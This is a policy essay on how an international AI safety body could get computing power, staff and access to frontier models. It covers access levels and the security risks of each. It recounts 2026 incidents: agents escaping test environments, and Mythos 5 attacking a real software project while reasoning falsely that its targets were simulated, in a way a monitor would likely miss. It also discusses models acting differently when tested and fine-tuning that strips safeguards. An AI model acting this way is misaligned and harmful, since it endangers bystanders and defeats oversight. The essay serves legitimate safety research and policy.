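# How an international AI safety body could obtain computing power, experts and access to frontier models without compulsion

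## The proposed institution and the three things it needs

The proposed international AI safety body would pool money and staff from several countries to test the most capable AI systems and research how to make them safe. National safety bodies already do some of this work, and the best known is in Britain. Any such body needs computing power, skilled people and access to the AI models. A handful of companies, most of them American, own most of the computing power and models and employ most of the skilled people. No treaty gives an international body the right to demand any of these, so it would need the agreement of companies, which have commercial reasons to refuse, and of governments, which may have reasons of their own.

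### The AI Safety Project

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contains an early version of the idea. Its eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies whose cooperation the plan would require, and academics such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The paper sketches four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would gather expert consensus on risks and opportunities, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would write standards and perhaps check that countries follow them. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology. The AI Safety Project would do technical research, with large computing resources, its own engineers and access to the companies' models.

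Ho and colleagues modelled the Project on CERN and ITER. CERN is the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states jointly pay for accelerators that few of them could afford alone. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, a joint venture of the European Union, the United States, China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea. Both are collaborations between governments, but Ho and colleagues noted that the Project need not be, and that its organisers should set it up to benefit from the AI safety expertise in companies and civil society.

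The comparison with CERN fails at one important point, because CERN's members own the collider, while the AI Safety Project would study models owned by competing companies. When Ho and colleagues describe the Project, they mention only in a parenthesis that it would get access to models through agreements with leading developers. They later identify model access as one of the two main obstacles.

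The Project's researchers would work on how to build and deploy advanced AI so that it is reliable and harder to misuse. Ho and colleagues list three strands: understanding and measuring a system's properties, including any dangerous capabilities; training methods that reduce risky behaviour; and rules for safe deployment, which cover security, monitoring and the response to accidents. The case for doing this internationally is partly economic. Safety research is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they paid, so each company and country tends to pay for too little of it. A joint project would collect contributions. Ho and colleagues also hoped that its standing, computing resources and access to models would attract researchers who would otherwise work on something else.

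They expected governments and companies already worried about the risks to start the institution, and named the US and UK governments and the leading AI laboratories. In the long run they wanted wide membership, so that other countries would recognise and use the results. Safety findings would be public. Inventions with commercial value could belong to the members jointly, or members could license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join.

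Ho and colleagues nonetheless declined to say that the Project was the best way to do this work. They worried that it might draw safety researchers away from the developers, where they may be most useful. They also saw a problem with access. Outsiders who can work closely with a model might copy it or learn how to reproduce it, and a company that fears this may not grant enough access for the research to be worth doing. To reduce this risk, they suggested restricting membership, compartmentalising information and using structured access, which means letting outsiders use or study a model under controls, without handing over a copy. They also pointed out that designing tests of a model does not require a copy of it, and that research requiring a copy may not need the newest model. They did not resolve the tension between restricting membership to reassure companies and broadening it to make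 the Project genuinely international.

### What the body would need, and who has it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Developers need compute to make them, which is processing power supplied mostly by specialised chips in large data centres. Each use of a finished model also takes compute. A safety body needs a lot of compute even if it never trains a frontier model, because it has to run its tests many times and train smaller models for experiments.

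Training produces the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the developer's knowledge. Nobody can recall weights once they have left a company's control, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out. Some developers still release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most frontier developers keep their weights private and sell API access, which lets customers send inputs to the developer's servers and receive outputs without getting a copy of the model.

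Models offered in this way come with safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. Safeguards protect the public but make testing harder. If a model refuses to help plan a cyberattack, the tester learns something about the safeguards but little about whether the model could have planned the attack. To find that out, the tester needs a version with the safeguards switched off, and if the model's weights are secret, only the developer can supply one. The developer's consent matters even more for pre-deployment testing, which happens before there is a public version to buy access to.

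A few companies hold all this because compute is expensive. Staying at the frontier takes a great deal of money, as Ho and colleagues noted in 2023, and the cloud-computing industry and its chip supply chain are concentrated in a few countries. The firms that can pay for the largest clusters of chips train the strongest models and own the resulting weights. They also train the experts, since there are few other places where an engineer can learn how a frontier model is built. The UK's AI Security Institute advertises in its recruitment pitch that it has senior staff who came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

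The companies control models less tightly than they control compute. The institute compared open and closed models on cyber tasks and found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A safety body can therefore download a model close to the frontier without asking anyone, but it cannot download the newest model before its release. That model matters most if the aim is to find a danger before the public is exposed to it.

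### Asking, bargaining and compelling

Leverage is whatever a safety body has or can offer that leads others to cooperate when it cannot force them. The term helps distinguish two kinds of voluntary cooperation. A body that merely asks for access depends on goodwill, because the company loses nothing by refusing. A body that bargains has something the company wants, such as test results the company could not produce itself, and the company gives that up if it refuses. Refusal is lawful in both cases, whereas under compulsion it is unlawful and penalized.

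The European Union's AI Act is an example of compulsion. It places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can require a provider to hand over documents. If the documents are insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For the evaluation, it can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that withholds access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

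No international body is likely to have such a power soon, because the companies' own governments would have to ratify a treaty granting it. The power might also not give a research body everything it wants. The Commission's authority rests on the European market, and a company can keep a model out of that market. In several incidents in the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that act on computer systems with some independence) broke out of their test environments and reached outside systems. According to Biometric Update, all of these incidents happened before the models had reached customers. An enforcement request can obtain a model and its paperwork, but probably not the willing help of the engineers who built it. Ho and colleagues thought that good safety research might depend on closeness to development.

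The categories overlap in practice. A body with no power to compel companies may belong to a government that has that power, and a company will consider this when the body asks for voluntary cooperation.

### The nearest existing bodies

The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute, or AISI, in 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with more than 100 technical staff, and it tests frontier models, in some cases before release. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. AISI cannot demand access to models, and in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) it wrote that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and wants to contribute expertise to a shared effort on standards.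 Its website promises recruits priority access to top models, but developers can withhold them. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had not shared the latest version of its Mythos model with AISI and had not explained why. Governments can also block access that a company is willing to give. In September 2026 the US government told OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until American officials had cleared them, and AISI regained its early access only in October.

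The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, read the two renamings as part of a wider turn among governments from safety towards innovation and competition. CAISI may have been renamed again, since AISI's post of October 2026 lists among its partners a US "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which is probably the same office, though AISI does not say so. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. It tests models and has voluntary agreements with American developers, but no statute of its own lets it demand a model. Biometric Update also describes the federal process for risky new models under Executive Order 14409 as voluntary. Yet in June 2026 a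 government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, so CAISI makes its requests as part of a government that has shown it can also give orders.

These institutes and their equivalents elsewhere have had a common forum since 2024, first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members met in Seoul in July 2026 to compare evaluation tools and discuss the difficulty of testing AI agents. At about the same time, they completed their first joint document on good evaluation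 practice. Members use the network to agree on methods, but the member institutes still test frontier models themselves, and the network has no right of access to anything. The EU can compel companies under its own law, but the other nine members cannot use that power.

The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose task is to build a shared base of evidence. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* describes it alongside its sister process, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which includes all countries. The panel assesses what others have found, but it does not test models and cannot require a company to give it access to one. When OpenAI disclosed that agents in a July evaluation had escaped and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the panel called the episode "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to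 losing human control. It could make that judgement because the facts were already public. The panel is close to the Commission on Frontier AI described by Ho and colleagues, who thought such a commission would pair naturally with a Safety Project that produced evidence for it to weigh.

The AI Safety Project would fill a gap, because the existing body with worldwide membership does not test models and the bodies that do are national. But it would start from a weaker position than AISI or CAISI. Each of those is backed by a government that has contracts, security clearances and intelligence to share, whereas an international project would have only what its members chose to share.

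### The proposals of autumn 2026

In June 2026, Gizmodo reported, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that would let the world act together, including by slowing frontier development when safety work needs time to catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, backed a global standards body that same summer. A future safety body could cite these statements when it asks the companies for access, but they do not commit either company to hand over a model.

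Governments were divided over whether to create new AI oversight bodies. On 1 September, a White House official said that Washington would press the other members of the G20, the group of major economies, not to set up any (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Three weeks later, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Regroup Playbook describes a more tentative joint declaration, led by Finland and Norway and backed by more than 30 countries, which urged countries to build on what the UN already has while they explore whether a new institution is needed.

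In the scientists' letter of 13 October, about 400 researchers from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to oversee the most capable AI systems with cyberattack skills. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* gives the main demands. The body would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of serious security incidents, which should eventually be public. Developers would at first keep frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks, under independent oversight. The signatories asked companies to adopt strict containment at once, without waiting for the new body.

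This is a different institution from the AI Safety Project, although Bengio supported both. A body that sets standards and records incidents resembles the Governance Organization of Ho and colleagues, and it could do much of its work with incident reports and inspections, without a research cluster or copies of model weights. The letter's signatories were also less willing to rely on agreement. Six large technology companies had signed a White House accord in September that has no formal enforcement mechanism, and the letter's signatories responded that voluntary commitments are not enough. If they are right, a safety body that depends on consent can at best be a step towards a stronger one.

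Not everyone accepted the diagnosis. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. The signatories partly agreed. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* recounts that they attributed some of the incidents to a lapse in ordinary cybersecurity that better procedures would have prevented. This weakens the case for a large research project as the first response, but not really the case for common standards, which are meant to prevent careless containment.

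The United Kingdom has made the most concrete offer. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has pitched the country as "honest brokers" between the nations that police AI, and it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. At the UN General Assembly in September, he said that Britain would use the presidency to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" (NDTV, *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*). On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact, after the city where G20 leaders are to meet on 27 and 28 November 2027. The same day, he told a parliamentary committee that the world could not wait until that meeting to act (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

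The prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles: human control over AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and use of the technology for the public good. Of these, only verification bears on access. In the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham spoke of independent experts who check how developers manage risk, "potentially embedded within the AI labs". An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. Byrne asked whether the companies would cooperate, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an evaluator had published about its safety work. Burnham replied that people in the companies were themselves worried about the pace and had told him that intervention was needed.

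In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham offers to open up AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries and to have it help companies with independent evaluation. AISI is also due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026. Building on AISI may be the quickest way to get something like an international safety body, because it already has staff, compute and working relations with the developers. But everyone who relied on AISI would share its dependence on American consent. Asked how long the restored access would last, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that anyone who relies on someone else's technology has to be clear-eyed about how permanent any outcome is, but that he was very confident Britain would be able to test the latest generation of models.

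Britain can claim to be a broker largely because it is not a contender. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centered AI made this argument to the Associated Press on 4 December, when representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic came to London to meet King Charles III. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles for responsible development for the occasion. The day before, on a visit to India, Narayan said that Britain and India would work together on technical standards, according to Asianet Newsable's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*.

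Meanwhile, the UN secretary-general urged countries on 24 November to put AI safeguards in place within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). The General Assembly scheduled an informal session on responsible AI for 15 December to build support ahead of the Global Dialogue in May 2027.

It is not clear whether the Manchester Compact would create a body at all. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, officials and industry figures say few people know what form the compact will take. One senior figure described the approach as close to a "coalition of the willing". Burnham would need both the United States and China to agree. Politico expected him to avoid any substantial move in Miami and to begin with private talks.

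## Levels of model access and what each lets a tester find out

When a company agrees to give a safety body access to a model, it may mean anything from an ordinary customer account to a desk in its offices and the records of how it trained the model. Deeper access lets a tester answer more questions but increases the developer's risk. Testers describe the levels of access with terms from software security. With black-box access, they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see how the model produces them. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, and white-box access adds all of them.

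*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts information about the model and time for testing as parts of access, alongside depth. A safety body would need to negotiate all three. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, testers can mostly run only the tests they already have, because they lack time to design new ones or to fix and rerun those that fail. A month of shallow access may therefore be more useful than a few days of deep access.

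### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described a middle course when developers were still arguing mainly about whether to publish their models or keep them secret. A developer can keep the model file on its own servers and let other people use the model without giving them a copy.

Shevlane divided the necessary controls into two groups. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Some are part of the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, and others are procedures, such as vetting and monitoring users and limiting the number of queries. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version, which would let them remove the use controls. Both kinds work much better when the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can then watch what users do, change the rules and withdraw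 access. Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which was available only to approved users.

Shevlane wrote mostly about customers, but he also suggested two arrangements for researchers. A researcher could write a program to analyse the inside of a model, which the developer would run before sending back the results. Or the developer could give trusted researchers deeper access if they promised not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. Shevlane did not settle how deep such study could go before it revealed too much, and much of the later work on testing addresses that question. He also imagined an organisation that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide what access each user gets. He meant this for developers too small to build their own systems, but an international safety body could do much the same.

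### What queries can and cannot show

The lowest level is the API access any customer gets, with the safeguards on and a limit on the number of queries. The tester can find out how the released product behaves for the public and whether known tricks for getting past the safeguards (jailbreaks) still work, but not what the model could do without the safeguards. The query limit may also prevent the tester from running enough trials for reliable statistics, and testing starts only after release. This access adds little to the risk the developer already takes with its customers.

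At the next level, the developer switches the safeguards off. It may supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse requests, or disable the filters that screen inputs and outputs. The tester can then measure something close to the model's full ability, and can switch the filters on and off to measure how much protection they add. A poor score may still mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester asked in the wrong way. The developer's risk rises sharply, because a dishonest tester, or a thief with an honest tester's password, could use the unprotected model for a real attack.

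Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries alone could not support a serious audit. Google had told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than reading its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues replied that there are too many possible inputs to search, so testers have to guess where the problems are and can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves. Queries can prove that a failure exists, but they cannot rule one out, however many harmless answers the model gives.

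Critics of testing by queries alone also object that it prevents a tester from studying the model and its filters separately. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. When a tester finds a flaw, queries reveal little about its cause. The usual remedy is to train the model on the examples that went wrong, which may not fix the problem.

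Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which stands to gain from wider access, but the argument about the number of inputs holds regardless of who makes it. The paper's conclusion is milder than its title. It asks auditors to disclose what access they had, and says that audits meant to give more assurance need more access.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. Queries test the actual system, work the same way however the developer built it, and carry less risk than deeper access. The paper also claims that query results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That is harder to accept now, because recent models often reason about whether they are in a test or a simulation and may act differently when they believe the situation is real.

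Black-box access has improved since 2024. As far as the public knew then, outside auditors of the leading models could do little more than query them and read some documentation. Charnock and colleagues now use the term for access that can include a helpful-only model, control over the filters and the text of the model's reasoning. They still agree with Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and cite work from 2025 in which researchers who tampered with a model's internals found dangerous abilities that queries had missed entirely.

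### Reasoning text and the Mythos 5 reviews

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, but customers may see only a summary. A tester who receives the full text can often tell whether a model failed at a task or declined to do it, and whether it suspected it was being tested. However, the text may not reflect what caused the action. The developer also faces the risk that a rival could train on the text, as it could on the model's other outputs.

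Two reviews of a cyber test that AISI ran between 25 and 28 July, both published on 23 October 2026, show how much a tester can learn from reasoning text and repeated runs. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off and the internet open. The models were supposed to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes on his weblog, counts 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone unconnected with the test. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned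 actions in nine of its 43 runs.

According to AISI (2026), it and Anthropic analysed the incident independently. AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The Indian Express reports that they gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far, as if it were resuming a long task, and then either let it carry on or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. By editing the summary, they could test whether a particular fact changed the model's behaviour.

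Adding that the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where its answer to a direct question was that an attack would harm real people. Its reasoning text often included invalid arguments that the people were simulated. According to The Indian Express, the researchers never found a bad argument for the opposite conclusion, that a target was real. AISI called this evidence of motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards letting the model continue with its task. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

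*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the original transcript from a chosen point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. A single run shows a tester only that something can happen. The replays showed that the attack was this model's usual next step from that point, and that the other models seldom took it. The 83 per cent applies only to that point, which was chosen because it was interesting, and does not measure how often Mythos 5 misbehaves in general. In another of Anthropic's experiments, reported by the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, the model continued in 98 per cent of cases after being told that it was harming people.

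AISI cautioned that reasoning text alone cannot establish why the model acted as it did, and that finding out would take further experiments and more information about its training. Newer Anthropic models were less inclined to continue once told of the harm. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason, which could be better training or better awareness of being tested. Testers cannot easily settle this from outputs, because a model that has improved and one that has noticed the test may give the same answers.

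Monitoring has the same weakness. Anthropic acknowledged that one of its automated monitors would probably have missed the behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made the behaviour look justified. The company also said the cyber safeguards on its general-release models, which were off for the test, would have caught it.

### Changing the model and looking inside it

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. A tester with permission to fine-tune sends the examples to the developer's servers, then queries the altered model to find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples undid most of a model's safety training. If an ability comes back that easily, the model probably never lost it, and someone who stole the model or a customer with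 fine-tuning rights could bring it back too.

If the ability does not come back, the tester knows only that those examples failed to restore it. The altered model is also poor evidence of how the original behaves in ordinary use. The developer worries that a successful test produces a working method for disabling the safeguards, and the method and its training examples are dangerous if they leak.

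A developer can also share log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model is to choose each possible next piece of text. Testers can use them to estimate how often a model would give a certain answer without asking it thousands of times, which helps when studying rare failures. But researchers have also used them to work out hidden details of a model's size and design.

Full white-box access includes the activations and gradients as well as the weights. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. Gradients measure how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output. A tester can use gradients to search methodically for an input that makes the model fail, whereas a tester who can only query the model has to rely on trial and error.

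An auditor can also use activations to test whether a model flatters users, for example by adjusting its answers to please conservatives or liberals, as Casper and colleagues describe. Conversations can turn up examples of this but cannot show that it never happens. With activations, the auditor can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not register the user's politics and so cannot adjust its answers to them. A similar classifier might help with the dispute over Anthropic's newer models by checking whether they register that they are being tested. These methods are still immature, as Casper and colleagues admit, and a classifier can show that information is present without showing that the model acts on it.

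At this level, the developer mainly fears that the weights will be stolen, but a tester rarely needs to take them away. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", which in their comparison of techniques lets a tester run every analysis that full access allows without being able to copy the model. A safety body could therefore promise never to hold the weights and lose little scientifically, provided the developer builds an interface flexible enough for the work. In 2024, building an interface that was both flexible and secure was an open research problem.

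### Checkpoints, records and staff

Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. A tester can compare them to find out when a bad tendency appeared and which stage of training probably caused it. Charnock and colleagues class this as black-box access, because the tester only queries each version, but few other kinds of access reveal as much about causes. By sharing checkpoints, the developer risks revealing how its training method works and exposing early versions that may have no safeguards.

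Access to training data can show a tester where an ability came from and whether the test questions were in the data, in which case a good score means little. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Developers guard their data closely because detailed knowledge of it would help a competitor copy the model. Instead of handing over everything, a developer can list the topics it left out, state what share of the data has dangerous uses, or let the tester search the data under supervision. The data is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, since a model may fail to learn something in its data or may combine harmless facts into something dangerous.

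A developer can also share its own test results in more or less detail. OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That was useful, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. With full reports and transcripts, a tester could look for mistakes in the company's methods, but the transcripts might contain dangerous details, such as information about particular pathogens.

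Some questions are about the company more than the model, such as whether it follows its own safety rules or uses a risky model internally before anyone outside has tested it. Harm can occur even if a model never reaches a customer, as it did in the incidents of summer 2026. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors need monitoring and governance records, information on how the company allocates its compute, and interviews with staff. Records of how the company monitors its models can show whether it noticed a problem and what it did next, which no test of the finished model will reveal.

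However, records may be incomplete, and staff may be mistaken or cautious in front of their employer. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how much an audit depends on what the company chose to say. They place best current practice at the lowest level. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Some findings also go out of date within days or weeks as the company changes its systems.

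### The RUSI taskforce's map of the risks

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out which kinds of access create which security risks. It came from a taskforce convened by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. It draws on 39 experts, including staff of frontier developers, testers and cybersecurity specialists, and on three workshops held between October and December 2025. It covers only the testing of closed models by private organisations and independent researchers. Because it excludes government regulators, an intergovernmental body would have to adapt the framework, though most of the risks would be the same.

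Hurel and colleagues take over a three-level scale from Charnock and colleagues:

- AL1 is black-box access with basic documentation.
- AL2 adds partial access to the internals, permission to fine-tune, and fuller information about training, safeguards and test results.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, including training data and internal findings.

The two groups define some levels differently. Charnock and colleagues count full reasoning text as black-box access (AL1), but Hurel and colleagues put it at AL2. So a company and a safety body that agree on "AL1" may still disagree about what the company has promised.

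Charnock and colleagues also suggest when to use each level. AL1 may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, and AL2 for a release with a significant jump in ability. They reserve AL3 for the biggest jumps, for decisions that depend on the test results, and for cases where privacy tools make it safe. A safety body that followed this advice would ask for the deepest access only occasionally, which should make the request easier to grant.

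The taskforce then matched types of access with types of harm. Theft means acquiring a working copy of the model, by taking the weights or by imitating its outputs. Reconstruction means that a rival learns enough about the method to build something similar. Manipulation is a lasting change to the model, whereas a safeguard bypass leaves the model unchanged. The taskforce treated weaponisation, the use of a model to do real-world harm, as a possible result of the others. The remaining categories are accidents, stolen passwords and access that continues after the agreement ends.

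A "high" rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that type of access. "Medium" means the access helps meaningfully, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. A dash means Hurel and colleagues gave no rating.

| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safeguard bypass | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
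| Queries and outputs | medium | low | – | high | medium | low | medium | medium |
| Reading the internals | high | medium | – | medium | medium | high | medium | – |
| Altering the internals | medium | – | high | high | high | medium | medium | high |
| Configuration | – | – | low | medium | – | medium | medium | medium |
| Training data | – | high | medium | low | medium | high | medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | medium | low | medium | low | high | medium | – |
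| Tools and test environment | – | – | – | medium | – | – | – | high |
| Computing infrastructure | medium | low | medium | low | medium | medium | high | high |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to alter a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access. A safety body could do a good deal of interpretability research with read-only access, which removes the risk of corrupting the model but not the risk of theft. Hurel and colleagues also say that queries and evaluation results carry the lowest risk overall. Their ratings do not quite support this, since queries and evaluation results each have at least one "high" rating, while configuration, which covers things like the standing instructions a developer gives its model, has none.

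The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the real incidents in the report had nothing to do with outside testing. The table is more useful as a negotiating checklist than as a measure of danger. It does show that black-box access can be risky and that white-box access need not be reckless, contrary to a common assumption. Some of the risks it lists have simple remedies, such as accounts that expire automatically when a test ends.

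### How models leak, and what prevention costs the tester

Copying the weights is the more serious of the two main leaks because it gives the thief the complete model permanently. Meta vetted the outside researchers who received its LLaMA model in February 2023, but the full model still soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

Someone can imitate a model without having its weights by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. An ordinary customer account is enough to attempt it, so a company gains little protection by refusing a safety body the access it already sells to the public. Log-probabilities and full reasoning text give an imitator more information to train on, so a company has better grounds for limiting access to those.

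Developers can protect themselves against both leaks, but the protections make testing harder. If testers work on the developer's premises, they can have full white-box access while the weights stay where they are. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 300 or more inspectors, from about 80 countries, visit nuclear sites. On-site testing requires travel and extra time, and testers have to use the company's equipment on its schedule. The company may also be able to watch the tests and learn how to pass them.

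Secure computing environments allow similar work to be done remotely. The tester can run programs on the model, but the system blocks them from exporting it. Casper and colleagues describe a variant in which testers develop their programs on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. This is safer for the developer, but it slows testers down because they cannot easily follow up a surprising result. Charnock and colleagues say the tools need to be more efficient for very large models. A ban on exporting data may also prevent other scientists from checking the findings.

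Hurel and colleagues recommend siloing information so that people see only what their part of the work requires. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of an audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The rest of the team must then rely on colleagues who may not be free to explain their conclusions. Siloing works worst for questions about the company as a whole, because a failure may become visible only when someone puts several pieces together. Brundage and colleagues also propose letting an AI system summarise documents too sensitive to share. The auditors would then depend on the accuracy of the summary.

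Staff vetting reduces the risk of a dishonest tester but delays the work and shrinks the pool of people who can do it. Vetting would be especially hard for an international body, because the governments and companies involved may not trust citizens of every member state. Confidentiality agreements can also prevent the body from publishing what it finds. Hurel and colleagues suggest that contracts strictly ban logging data in a way that would allow distillation. If lawyers drafted this ban too broadly, it could hinder good research such as the reviews of Mythos 5, which depended on saved transcripts and many repeated runs.

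Charnock and colleagues think that measures like these can probably keep the risks manageable, but their evidence comes largely from other industries. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to carry secrets to a rival, because rivals try to hire them. Neither paper measures how often testers leak. AISI's July incident also exposed a danger that neither paper treats as central. The model under test may act on the outside world from the tester's own systems. AISI has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring, and any company asked to supply an unprotected model will want similar precautions.

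### Open-weight models as a substitute

An open-weight model requires none of these negotiations. A safety body can read the model's activations, fine-tune it and run it as often as the body's own compute allows. The body can also keep the same version for years and let other scientists repeat the work. The developer cannot cut off access if it dislikes the results.

The obvious drawback of open-weight models is that they lag some months behind the frontier. AISI measured this lag only on cyber tasks, so it may be longer or shorter for other abilities. For many research questions, the lag hardly matters. A body can use open-weight models to develop tests, learn how to detect hidden knowledge from activations, and study how fine-tuning breaks safeguards. Some results carry over to closed models. Casper and colleagues note that researchers used an open model to develop several of the most effective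 attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which were leading closed models in 2023.

Open-weight models are also worth testing for their own sake, because criminals can download them. Hurel and colleagues mention WormGPT, a tool for writing malicious software and fraudulent messages, whose creator said he built it by fine-tuning an open model.

But an open-weight model cannot substitute for a particular closed one. In Anthropic's replays, the rate of attack ranged from 0 to 83 per cent among models in the same situation, so one model's behaviour is weak evidence about another's. A tester also cannot use a downloaded model to check a closed-model company's filters, monitoring or internal decisions. A company that publishes a model's weights may still withhold the training data and decline to answer questions about the model. A safety body could sensibly do most of its work on methods with open-weight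 models and save its requests to companies for the newest systems.

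## Where a safety body can get computing power

A safety body can rent or buy chips and run open-weight models on them, or it can pay a developer for each use of a closed model. Chips alone are not enough to run a closed model, because it runs only where its developer has put the weights.

### What each kind of work costs

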